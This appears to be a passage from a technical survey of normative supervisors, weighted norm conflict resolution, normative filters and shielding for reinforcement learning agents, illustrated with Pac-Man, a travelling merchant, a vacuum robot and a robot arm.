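The supervisor gives the agent the actions with the lowest violation count. If the lowest count is zero, these are exactly the compliant actions. Counting prohibitions separately also removes the need for a default rule in cases like jaywalking, because a prohibition is broken only if the forbidden thing appears in the answer set.

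The newer module separates the norms from knowledge about how the environment works. In the 2021 Pac-Man version, the rules about which cells are in range were part of the norm base. The newer module keeps such information in a knowledge base, which might contain the rule that going north from cell (0, 0) leads to cell (0, 1). A user can then change the norms without changing the description of the environment, and can also attach a short note in plain English to each norm. The module uses these notes when it explains why it allowed one action and not another.

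Neufeld and van Berkel test it on a simulated taxi that must get to safety in a hurricane. Being at the shelter counts as being safe, and so does being at home if there is no risk of flooding. Like the merchant who can unload or sing, the taxi can fulfil one obligation in two ways. At either place the answer set contains "at safety", so the module records no violation of that obligation and doesn't have to determine which place the taxi ought to be in.

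## What should the agent do when every action breaks a norm?

Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost next to it on each side. Under the supervisor's cautious model, either stopping or moving towards a ghost counts as eating a ghost, so the compliant set is empty. But the policy needs at least one action to choose from.

The supervisor could return the full list of actions instead, but the agent would then act as if there were no norms. Some non-compliant actions are also better than others. Neufeld gives the example of an agent that ought to do a and, failing that, ought to do b, when only b and c are available. Neither action complies, but b is clearly preferable. The supervisor's original test doesn't distinguish between them because, as *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* explains, the non-concurrence rules turn the duty to do a into a ban on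 every other action, and this ban defeats the duty to do b.

The supervisor therefore needs a second procedure, which selects the least-violating set A_NC(s) when the compliant set is empty.

### Scoring an action by its rules

The 2021 supervisor gives each action a score. To score action a, it adds O(a) to the theory as a fact, as though the action were obligatory, and runs SPINdle. It then ignores the conclusions and reads the prover's log. Rules that forbid a now contradict a fact, so the log lists them as defeated, while rules that require a appear as applied. Rules whose conditions fail don't count. The score is

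score(a) = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The supervisor returns the action with the highest score. If several tie, it returns them all and the policy picks the one with the highest Q-value.

Neufeld and colleagues (2022) say the score was inspired by a principle from the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy. Kumārila, a seventh-century author, discussed this principle as a way to resolve conflicts among the commands of the Vedas by preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. In the paper's Pac-Man tests, the supervisor took 45.6 milliseconds on average to evaluate the non-compliant actions, but it rarely had to do so.

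They also tested the score on a contrary-to-duty obligation, under which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts but, if it does eat one, must do so standing still. They reused a deadlock from an earlier game, with one ghost directly east of Pac-Man and another around the corner to the northwest. With the new norm, the supervisor returned only "stop", because going east or west would break both norms. To get this result, they had to add rules under which an assumed duty to move towards a ghost implied a duty to eat it, and rank those rules above the ban on eating ghosts.

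A weakness of the score is that satisfied norms can cancel out broken ones. An action that satisfies three norms and breaks three others gets a score of 0, which ranks it above an action that satisfies none and breaks one.

The 2022 article gives the same formula, but Neufeld later described its algorithm as counting only the applicable rules that directly conflict with each action, and returning the actions with the fewest conflicts. The two actions above have 3 and 1 such conflicts, so the algorithm would return the second.

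However, a norm conflicts directly with an action only if it is about that action. The merchant's norms are about danger and negotiation, and neither is about fighting or unloading. Unless a programmer rewrites them as norms about particular actions, every action has zero conflicts, so counting conflicts can't distinguish between the actions.

### Counting violations

The 2024 procedure counts violations in the sense of the repaired definition. For a state s and an action a, it works as follows:

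1. Build a theory from the norms, the labels of s, the negations of all other labels, and a itself as a fact.
2. Run SPINdle once and set the count to zero.
3. Go through every statement p in the theory. If SPINdle has returned both +∂O p (p is obligatory) and −∂C p (p is refuted as a fact), add one to the count.
4. Return the count, |viol(s, a)|.

The supervisor does this for each available action and keeps those with the lowest count:

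A_NC(s) = the actions a in A(s) for which |viol(s, a)| is smallest

Suppose the merchant had to enter a dangerous area and bandits have attacked. As before, it must negotiate, and unloading counts as negotiating. Another norm, ⇒O ¬danger, forbids it from being in a dangerous area at all.

The merchant can fight, try to escape or unload. Every action commits at least one violation, because "danger" is a fact and ¬danger is obligatory. Negotiating is also obligatory, and only unloading counts as negotiating here. If the merchant fights or tries to escape, the rule that agents take one action at a time implies that it isn't unloading, so SPINdle refutes "negotiate" and there are two violations. If it unloads, SPINdle can prove "negotiate", so there is only one.

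| Action | Breaks "stay out of danger"? | Breaks "negotiate"? | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Escape | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Unload | Yes | No | 1 |

The compliant set is empty and the least-violating set is {unload}, so the merchant gives up its goods, even if fighting has a higher Q-value. If singing also counted as negotiating, the least-violating set would be {unload, sing}.

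Counting violations respects the contrary-to-duty obligation because every action shares the first violation, so the comparison depends on the duty to negotiate, which applies only because the merchant is somewhere it shouldn't be. The count also ranks the actions correctly in the gentle murder case, with zero violations for not killing, one for killing gently and two for killing brutally.

### The output always has the fewest violations

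On paper, the supervisor has two procedures, one for finding compliant actions and another for deadlocks. Neufeld proved that together they amount to a single rule. If A_N(s) is the set the supervisor returns, then in every state

A_N(s) = the actions a in A(s) for which |viol(s, a)| is smallest

The proof has two cases. If some actions comply, the supervisor returns exactly those. They have no violations and every other action has at least one, so they are exactly the actions with the lowest violation count. If no action complies, the supervisor returns A_NC(s), which is by definition the set of actions with the lowest violation count.

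A program can therefore count the violations for each action and return the actions with the fewest, without checking whether any action complies. The output is never empty as long as the agent has at least one action.

The result covers only violations in the current step, as the programmer has encoded them. It doesn't minimize violations over a whole run, which an agent has to learn to do. When several actions tie for the fewest violations, the agent takes the most rewarding one, even if it is morally the worst of them.

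### What counts as one violation?

The number of violations counted depends on how the programmer writes the norms. The 2024 algorithm goes through statements, not rules, so repeating a norm changes nothing. If one rule bans dangerous areas and another bans them at night, a merchant in a dangerous area at night breaks both rules, but the algorithm finds only one violation, ¬danger. Counting conflicting rules instead could give two.

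Splitting a norm into two different statements does change the count. Suppose the merchant must also protect its employer's goods, and unloading breaks this duty. Fighting and unloading then have two violations each. Now suppose a programmer replaces "negotiate" with two duties, "stop fighting" and "offer the bandits something", or replaces "protect the goods" with "protect the wood" and "protect the ore". If the merchant is carrying both wood and ore, the counts are:

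| How the norms are written | Fight | Unload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each duty as one norm | 2 | 2 | Tie, so the Q-values decide |
| "Negotiate" as two norms | 3 | 2 | Unload |
| "Protect the goods" as two norms | 2 | 3 | Fight |

Each version asks much the same of the merchant, but the least-violating action differs.

One remedy is to make the programmer specify what to count. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), the rules can contain "costly" variables for this purpose. A rule against shoplifting can penalize the agent for each unpaid object it takes out of the shop, so stealing three things is worse than stealing one. A rule that only recorded whether the agent shoplifted would count one violation in both cases. The programmer still has to choose the unit, but anyone reading the rule can see it.

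The count also leaves out norms that a stronger norm has overridden. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* discusses a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. If the duty to speed outranks the limit, the logic no longer derives an obligation to keep to the limit, so speeding counts as zero violations. That seems right if the emergency wasn't the parent's fault, but less clearly right for an agent that got itself into a conflict it could have avoided.

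### Weighing violations

Simply counting violations also gives them all equal weight. Suppose an agent can avoid killing a person only by breaking a promise and telling a lie. An agent that minimizes the number of violations would kill the person gently, which breaks one norm, rather than spare them, which breaks two.

The same problem arises in Plato's dilemma, where the agent must either break its promise to meet a friend or neglect its duty to help a child. Each option violates one norm, so the agent chooses whichever earns more reward, even if the programmer has ranked one duty above the other.

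Neufeld suggests weighted violations as future work, with such dilemmas in mind. The supervisor could then add up the weights of an action's violations instead of counting them. If failing to help the child had weight 10 and failing to meet the friend had weight 1, the woman would go to the hospital. As long as every weight is positive, compliant actions still have a total of zero and all others have a higher total, so the supervisor would still return the compliant actions whenever any exist.

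An earlier method, from *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), gives each norm a weight. It expresses norms in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until", and applies them to an agent whose actions have uncertain results. A norm such as "always keep the rooms clean" is difficult because a single mess breaks it permanently. If no policy can satisfy all the norms, every policy has zero probability of doing so, and that probability gives the agent no basis for choosing.

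Kasenberg and Scheutz let the agent suspend norms temporarily. At each step, it chooses an ordinary action and which norms, if any, to suspend. Suspending a norm for one step adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The norm's record of progress stays unchanged, so the agent can go back to following it afterwards. Before the agent starts, a planner searches for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, discounting later penalties by a factor γ.

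They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Avoid damage to yourself | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

With γ = 0.99, the robot made these choices:

- **A puddle that would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps.** Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, while vacuuming costs 200. The robot waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if it needs cleaning.
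- **Broken glass that would damage the robot and could injure a person.** The person enters the room with probability 0.125 at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step costs 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming costs 200, so the robot vacuums.
- **The same glass, but the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone.** Interrupting the call has an expected cost of 3.96, and leaving the glass there forever costs 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and leaves the glass.

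If all the weights were 1, the same sums would come to 2.97 for waiting for the puddle to evaporate and 1 for damage, so the robot would damage itself to avoid three steps with a dirty floor.

Unlike the supervisor's count, this method accounts for how likely a violation is, how long it lasts and what it leads to. But the choice can depend on the discount factor as well as the weights. Leaving the glass forever incurs a total penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 but 1,000 at γ = 0.999. At the higher value, the robot would vacuum up the glass, even though the norms and their weights are the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. They also consider minimizing the average penalty per step, but over an infinite run a temporary violation would add nothing to that average.

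The planner must also know the transition probabilities, which Q-learning doesn't require. Its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms, because each norm doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations. With 20 norms, there are more than a million combinations for every ordinary action. According to Neufeld, the method can't represent constitutive norms and has no natural way to express strong permissions.

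Someone also has to choose the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz's companion paper, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, gives an algorithm that computes them from an agent's observed behaviour. These weights reflect how that agent traded off the norms, which may not be how it should have.

In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026), the agent also chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. The logic allows an action to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, so in a direct conflict the agent breaks one norm or the other and adds that norm's weight to the total. Under defeasible deontic logic, the conflict would add nothing if the two norms had equal rank.

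Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic also represents the agent's beliefs, so it can distinguish the best decision given those beliefs from the best decision given the facts. They identify conditions under which the two are the same. Under those conditions, a program can quickly translate the choice into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which some logical constraints must hold and the solver minimizes the total weight of the others it breaks. Existing solvers can then find the best decision.

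## How well does filtering a trained agent's actions work?

Neufeld uses the term "online compliance checking" for a supervisor filtering a trained agent's actions at every step of operation. Neufeld and colleagues first tested it on Pac-Man in 2021, running 100 games under each of six conditions.

Two policies were trained on the game's score alone. The "hungry" policy could tell scared ghosts from ordinary ones and learned to hunt the scared ones. The "safe" policy couldn't tell them apart, so it learned to avoid all ghosts.

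| Policy | Norms enforced | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None | 88% | 1189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry | None | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe | Vegan | 89% | 1193.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | Vegan | 92% | 1211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry | Vegetarian (blue ghosts protected) | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
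| Hungry | Vegetarian, plus a "danger" norm | 87% | 1336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The hungry policy is the harder test because it learned to eat ghosts. Without the supervisor, it ate 170 ghosts in 100 games and won 87 of them. With the supervisor enforcing the vegan norm, it ate no ghosts and won 92 games.

Pac-Man's average score fell by 292 points. The 1.7 ghosts it used to eat per game were worth 340 points, and the five extra wins added about 50 points per game, since a win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss. So the filter lowered the score almost entirely by removing the points for eating ghosts.

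The samples are small, though. An average of 0.01 ghosts per game means one ghost in 100 games, and five extra wins could easily be luck.

### Why a filtered Pac-Man still ate ghosts

Under the supervisor, Pac-Man ate four ghosts that the norms protected, three with the safe policy and one in the first vegetarian condition. Neufeld and colleagues found three situations in which this can happen. Two are deadlocks, in which Pac-Man is either in a corridor between two scared ghosts or in a dead end with a scared ghost at the only exit. In the third, described earlier, Pac-Man and an ordinary ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment.

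In their 2022 article, they argue that the first two are the only possible deadlocks in vegan Pac-Man, because two ghosts can't block three or more exits. But this assumes that each ghost blocks only one exit. The cautious model forbids any move that would bring Pac-Man within one step of a scared ghost, so a ghost diagonally next to Pac-Man can block two exits. If a second ghost is right beside Pac-Man at the third exit, it rules out both that exit and stopping. A third kind of deadlock is therefore possible wherever the maze has an open square of two by two cells. It must be rare, since none of the violations they examined took this form.

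They could examine the violations because the supervisor saves a timestamped violation report whenever no action complies. The report contains the state of the game, the available actions and the actions the supervisor returned. According to Neufeld's dissertation, anyone can later feed the recorded state back into the supervisor to see which rules applied and which conclusions SPINdle derived.

The supervisor reports only the violations it detects, so it does not report the power pellet coincidence. Neufeld and colleagues noticed the coincidence because Pac-Man had eaten a blue ghost and no report explained why.

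With this information, they identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and wrote a norm to keep it away from them:

⇒O ¬enterDanger

Further rules define what counts as entering danger. For example, going north counts if it would bring Pac-Man within range of one of these places while a ghost is nearby. The policy needed no retraining. Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games, compared with one before.

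That is a difference of a single ghost, and a larger test didn't confirm it. In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues trained the hungry policy on 250 games instead of 100 and tested it on 1,000. Vegetarian Pac-Man then ate no blue ghosts with or without the danger norm. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the better-trained policy stayed out of the dead end even without the norm, because there is no food in it. The norm didn't lower the win rate in this test, as Pac-Man won 90.1% of games with it and 89.3% without.

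### Switching between two policies

The 2019 study behind vegan Pac-Man first appeared as a preprint by Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. Their agent never receives the rule against eating ghosts. It has to work the rule out from examples, in four steps:

1. A demonstrator plays 100 games while avoiding ghosts. Noothigattu and colleagues used a program for this, and had it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error.
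2. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers rewards from behaviour, estimates what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. It found a small reward for eating food and a very large penalty for eating ghosts.
3. One policy trains on these inferred rewards, and another trains on the ordinary game score.
4. A third component, the orchestrator, decides at every step which of the two policies to follow.

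The orchestrator chooses which policy to follow based on the distance to the nearest scared ghost. It also needs a weight λ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the inferred rewards count relative to the game score. At moderate weights, it learned to follow the reward-seeking policy while no ghost was scared. As soon as Pac-Man ate a power pellet, it switched to the norm-following policy until the effect wore off.

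The norm-following policy on its own performed about as well as the supervisor with the safe policy. Both averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten per game, or three in 100 games, and the supervisor's average score was slightly lower (1193.4 versus 1268.5).

The approaches differ more in the work they require from users. With the supervisor, someone has to write down each norm. Learning from examples avoids this, but each new norm requires new demonstrations and retraining. An observer can see which of the two policies is in control, but not why that policy selects a particular move.

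The agent's behavior is also sensitive to the weight λ, a setting the supervisor does not have. When Noothigattu and colleagues set λ to 0.215 or less, the agent ate a lot of ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. A user who sets the weight slightly too low therefore gets an agent that ignores the norm almost completely.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that Pac-Man's behaviour here is presumably ethical only to the extent that it doesn't eat ghosts. The supervisor's Pac-Man tests use the same narrow measure.

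### Larger tests with more norms

The 2022 article repeated the vegan test over 1,000 games and added several new sets of norms. Neufeld's dissertation added one more set, which gives the blue ghost extra protection. The table shows the results for the hungry policy.

| Norms enforced | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten in 1,000 games | Orange ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
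| None | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 870 | 870 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1209.9 | 23 | 20 |
| Vegan, with extra protection for the blue ghost | 90.6% | 1207.8 | 2 | 34 |
| Vegan until the first violation, then anything goes | 91.4% | 1231.7 | 48 | 49 |
| Vegan until the first violation, then ghosts of that colour are allowed | 90.6% | 1215.8 | 25 | 43 |
| Vegan, and power pellets are off limits | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 | 0 |
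| Vegan, and the areas around power pellets are off limits | 0% | −175.0 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain vegan norm, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts instead of 1,740, a drop of about 97.5%, and won as often as before. At that rate, he would eat about four ghosts in 100 games, so the perfect result from 2021 was probably partly luck, though the policy had also had less training then.

Adding a norm that specifically forbids eating blue ghosts gives the blue ghost extra protection. Eating a blue ghost then breaks two norms, while eating an orange one breaks only one, so when Pac-Man is caught between the two, the supervisor directs it to the orange ghost. Pac-Man still ate two blue ghosts, both at the exit of the dead end, where there was no orange ghost to choose instead.

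Two sets of norms contain permissions that take effect after a violation. Under "anything goes", Pac-Man broke the vegan norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, so 42 of them were legal. When the permission covered only ghosts of the same colour, there were 57 violations and 68 ghosts eaten. Neufeld and colleagues note that both violation counts are higher than the 43 under the plain vegan norm. They suggest that the extra points from legal ghosts affected what the agent learned and led it into situations where it couldn't avoid eating one. But a rise from 43 to 55 in 1,000 games is small enough to be chance. Their concern is still reasonable, because a filter doesn't change the rewards, and here a first violation gave the agent access to more of them.

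Pac-Man's norms are nearly all prohibitions, but Neufeld also ran the Travelling Merchant under two sets of norms that include duties. The "pacifist" merchant, which must avoid danger and negotiate when attacked, gave up its goods in the first dangerous area and took the route around the second. The "environmentally friendly" merchant, which may cut down trees only to get wood when it has none, took wood from the first tree it came to and collected only ore after that. In both cases the merchant complied with the norms, including the contrary-to-duty obligation. However, this was a demonstration on one small map in a deterministic environment.

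### A robot arm that has to see for itself

The supervisor in these games receives exact information about where everything is. Waldner and colleagues tested what happens without this information in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (September 2026). A simulated robot arm pushes a 9 cm wide cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The cube starts in an outer cell and has to reach the opposite one, but the law forbids the centre cell, which is on the direct route.

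The robot works from a camera image and the position of its own arm. It compares plans of up to three pushes using a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each push. Smaller programs called probes read the cube's predicted position from the network. The robot carries out the first push of the best plan and then plans again. It is a planner, not a reinforcement learning agent, but the legal module does a similar job to the supervisor's, using defeasible deontic logic to determine which moves are illegal.

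The laws include exceptions and repairs as well as the ban on the centre:

- A yellow sign obliges the robot to take the cube to a yellow checkpoint cell first.
- At the checkpoint, the sign turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre so far, and red if it hasn't.
- A green sign permits the centre cell. A red sign stops the robot from moving the cube.
- If the cube is in the centre illegally, the robot must move it to the nearest legal cell.

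Waldner and colleagues compared four agents, with 400 runs each:

- The "realistic" agent ignores the law.
- The "social" agent deletes every push that it predicts will be illegal, as a filter would.
- The "deviant" agent keeps illegal pushes in its plans but adds a penalty for each one, equal to half a cell of progress towards the goal.
- The "oracle" is a social agent with perfect perception. It reads the cube's true position from the simulator.

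A run counted as legal if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell. The social agent stayed legal in 64.7% of runs, about 5.9 times the rate of the realistic agent. It reached the goal in 66.2% of runs, while the realistic agent almost always did. The social agent's two figures are close because an illegal move turns the sign red at the checkpoint, and the robot is then stuck.

The deviant agent reached the goal in 95.8% of runs, but it kept the whole cube out of the forbidden centre in only 44.8%. Penalising violations by half a cell thus protected the centre much less than removing the violating actions.

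The robot also responded to changes in the law. The social agent pushed the cube into the centre in 7.4% of the decisions where it could have done so while the centre was forbidden, and in 53.5% when a green sign permitted it. In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a law during the run that required the robot to return the cube to its starting cell. They also reset the sign, which cancelled any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 114 of those the robot had moved it to a legal cell by the next step.

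### False facts

The oracle, which had perfect perception, stayed legal in 93% of runs, 28.3 percentage points more than the social agent. The two agents had the same laws and the same planner, so the difference comes from errors about where the cube is or will be. Waldner and colleagues call this the "grounding isomorphism gap".

On average, the predicted position was off by 3.1 cm, almost a quarter of a cell. For one push in ten, the prediction was off by at least 6.7 cm, and for one in a hundred by at least 19 cm, which is more than a cell. If the world model predicts that the cube will stop just outside the centre, the logic correctly classifies the push as legal given that prediction, but the cube may still end up in the centre.

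Errors can also make the robot correct violations that never happened. The social agent derived the duty to leave the centre 129 times. In 61 cases the cube was there, but in the other 68 the probe had misread its position, and the robot changed its goal to repair a violation it hadn't committed. The legality figures don't reflect these pointless detours, because a run that includes one still counts as legal.

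Waldner and colleagues found these false alarms by comparing the true positions with a log that records, for every legal decision, the rule that applied and the facts behind it. The log serves the same purpose as the violation reports but also covers decisions that seemed compliant. This wider coverage matters because a robot that misreads its surroundings won't report the violations it fails to notice.

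Adding a safety margin, so that the robot treated the cube as if it extended 4 cm further than it does, raised the share of legal runs from 64.7% to 88.7%. The success rate rose too. The margin is large enough to cover typical errors but not the rare ones of 19 cm. Pac-Man's cautious model uses the same idea.

### Several faithful readings of one rule

Even with perfect information, someone has to decide what "the cube must not be in the centre cell" means. The law could refer to the middle of the cube or to any part of it, and it could apply throughout each push or only where the cube comes to rest. Neither the law's wording nor its translation into logic settles this. Waldner and colleagues call this the "ontological isomorphism gap".

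To measure it, they rescored the same runs under each reading, checking only the ban on the centre cell. The table shows the percentage of runs that count as legal.

| Agent | Middle of the cube, whole path | Any part of the cube, whole path | Middle of the cube, at rest | Any part of the cube, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 13.8% | 11.3% | 35.2% | 13.0% |
| Social | 94.8% | 65.5% | 97.8% | 83.3% |
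| Deviant | 55.7% | 44.8% | 68.0% | 49.7% |

For the social agent, the figure ranges from 65.5% to 97.8% depending on how the rule is read, although the robot did the same thing each time. In 17.8% of its runs, the whole cube was outside the centre whenever it came to rest, but part of it crossed the centre in between. Those runs are legal under some readings and illegal under others.

Rescoring shows that a compliance rate means little unless the reading of the rules is reported with it, though it can't show how the robot would have behaved if it had planned under a different reading. Waldner and colleagues suggest that each rule should come with the practical definition its drafters intended, so that others can check the engineer's choice.

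### Why a filter can't plan around the norms

The supervisor would still have a design problem even with better perception and clearer rules. It judges one step at a time, and the policy it filters learned its Q-values without any norms.

Filtering can hurt a trained agent's performance, as it did in the Pac-Man tests that forbade power pellets. Pac-Man won only 13.9% of those games, compared with 90.7% under the vegan norm alone. Without power pellets, it can't eat ghosts, but it can still win in theory, because power pellets don't count as food.

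Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons. The ban creates four more places where ghosts can trap Pac-Man, since the supervisor won't let it escape through a power pellet, even to save its life. The policy also doesn't take the ban into account. Suppose the best route leads north through a power pellet. The supervisor removes "north", and the next-best action may be to stop. At the next step nothing important has changed, so Pac-Man stops again. It can remain there until a ghost eats it. (In the version that put whole areas off limits, some of the food was inside them, so winning was impossible.)

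A small maze can have a similar effect even with the ordinary vegan norm. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses a five-by-three grid with one ghost, one power pellet and 11 food pellets. Over 1,000 games, the supervisor reduced the ghosts eaten per game from 0.851 to zero. But the share of games won fell from 68.5% to 46.6%, and the average score fell from 441.71 to 25.22. About 170 of the 416 lost points came from ghosts that Pac-Man no longer ate, and most of the rest came from games that it now lost. Neufeld's dissertation suggests that Pac-Man lost more often because a small grid has few safe places, so a wrong move is more likely to end the game. In the large maze, Pac-Man had enough room to choose its second-best action without much harm.

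Planning one step at a time can also lead to avoidable violations. Neufeld illustrates this with the version of the self-driving car example in which a one-way street leads to the private road on the car's route. At the last junction before that street, the car can turn into it or take another road. Neither choice breaks a rule, so the supervisor allows both. The car follows its planned route into the one-way street, where it can no longer avoid a violation.

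At the end of the street, driving on to the private road and reversing are both illegal. If each breaks one norm, the supervisor picks the action with the higher Q-value, which is probably driving on, since the planned route goes that way. The car then breaks a norm that it could have kept by taking the other road, even though the supervisor chose an action with the fewest violations at every step.

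A programmer could prevent this with a norm against entering that street, like the danger norm in Pac-Man. But someone would have to foresee every such situation, and Neufeld and colleagues concede that suitable rules may not always exist. Looking several steps ahead, as the robot arm does, requires a model that predicts the results of actions, and the model's errors can cause violations. The alternative is to include the norms in training, so that the car learns to avoid the one-way street because it leads to a violation.

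## Can the compliant actions be worked out before the agent runs?

The supervisor runs its theorem prover at every step. One run takes about a millisecond in Pac-Man, which is fast enough for a single game, but training an agent on the prover's conclusions can take thousands or even millions of games. Much of that work is repeated, because the conclusions depend only on the facts, the norms and the action. Each time bandits attack the merchant, for example, the prover derives the same conclusions again.

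### The normative filter

Neufeld removes the repetition with a normative filter, a table that gives the number of violations for each combination of relevant facts and action. A program builds it once, before training:

1. List the state labels that appear in at least one norm. The others can't affect the conclusions.
2. Go through every combination of these labels being true or false.
3. For each combination and each action, build the theory and count the violations, using the violation-counting algorithm described earlier.
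4. Store the count under that combination and action.

When the agent reaches a state, it looks up the count for each available action and keeps the actions with the lowest count. The supervisor would have computed the same counts, so the agent ends up with the same set of actions.

The first step matters a great deal. The merchant's states can carry 38 different labels, which makes about 275 billion combinations. But the pacifist norms mention only two of the labels, "danger" and "attacked". ("Negotiate" is not a label, because the logic derives it.) Two labels have four combinations, so the merchant's three responses to bandits need just 12 entries:

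| Danger | Attacked | Fight | Escape | Unload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is never used, because bandits attack only in dangerous areas. Neufeld notes that leaving out combinations that no state has would shrink the table, but his algorithm includes them for simplicity.

Building the merchant's filter took 484 milliseconds. Training for 500 episodes (complete runs through the map) took 3.34 milliseconds with the filter and 732.62 with the supervisor. Training for 3,000 episodes took 20.85 and 4,541.65 milliseconds, respectively. Including the time needed to build it, the filter takes less total time than the supervisor after roughly 330 episodes.

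### When the table becomes too large

Each additional fact doubles the number of entries in the table. With five actions, 10 facts need 5,120 entries, which would take the prover about six seconds at 1.1 milliseconds per entry. Twenty facts need about 5.2 million entries, which would take about an hour and a half, and 30 facts need about 5.4 billion, which would take about 68 days.

Working out the compliant actions in advance would be far harder for Pac-Man if the norms referred to exact positions. The larger maze has 220 cells, so Pac-Man and two ghosts would need 660 position labels. Even after removing impossible combinations of labels, such as those that put Pac-Man in two cells at once, there would be up to 10.6 million ways to place the three characters.

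Better labels would solve this. Suppose another program works out, for each of the five actions, whether it would bring Pac-Man within range of a scared ghost. The vegan norm then needs only five labels, and the table has 160 entries. But the definition of "within range" moves from the norm base into ordinary code, where someone reading the norms won't see it.

The table also contains only numbers, so finding out which norm an action broke requires running the prover again on that state. Neufeld suggests doing this automatically whenever the agent chooses an action with a count above zero.

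### Shields and looking ahead

Neufeld's filter was partly inspired by shielding, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed for safety constraints. A shield also relies on work done in advance, but it needs a model of how the environment can change and a specification in linear temporal logic. This logic describes whole runs, not single moments, using a few operators:

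- **Next (X p):** p holds at the next step.
- **Always (G p):** p holds now and at every later step.
- **Eventually (F p):** p holds now or at some later step.
- **Until (p U q):** q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that.

For example, G(red → stop) is true of a run if the car stops every time the light is red.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second may flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Building the shield takes five steps:

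1. Turn the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the run so far and enters an error state if the run breaks the specification.
2. Turn the rough knowledge about water flows into a second automaton, which covers everything the tank might do.
3. Combine the two into a game between the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses how the water level changes. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
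4. Delete every state from which the environment could force an error, and repeat until there are none left to delete.
5. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank to 100 litres. Opening the valve breaks no rule at that moment, so a normative filter, which checks only the current step, would allow it. Similarly, a shield with a road map could keep the self-driving car out of the one-way street that leads to the private road.

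However, someone has to supply the model, which Q-learning and the filter don't need. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must cover everything that can actually happen. If it does, the shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in the model.

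A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Neufeld and colleagues compare the normative supervisor to the first kind, while *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes it as the second. The choice between them makes little difference for a trained agent with fixed Q-values. If the agent ranks all its actions and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one, the agent takes the same action it would have chosen from a list of safe actions.

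A more serious difference is that a shield can deadlock, leaving the agent with no allowed action. A shield is useful only if this never happens. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a shield "non-blocking" if it allows at least one action at the start and every allowed action leads only to states where it again allows at least one. Norms often make such a shield impossible. The merchant's only way out of its home leads through a dangerous area, so a shield against danger could at best keep it at home forever. The normative filter avoids deadlock by falling back on the actions with the fewest violations.

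### Why "always" does not mean "ought"

Temporal logic can express deadlines and sequences, which defeasible deontic logic can't, and it comes with mature software. It would be convenient to write norms in it directly. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that this goes wrong, using a fictional privacy law with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
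2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it is a defence.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The law excuses the offence of collecting the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and they all agreed.

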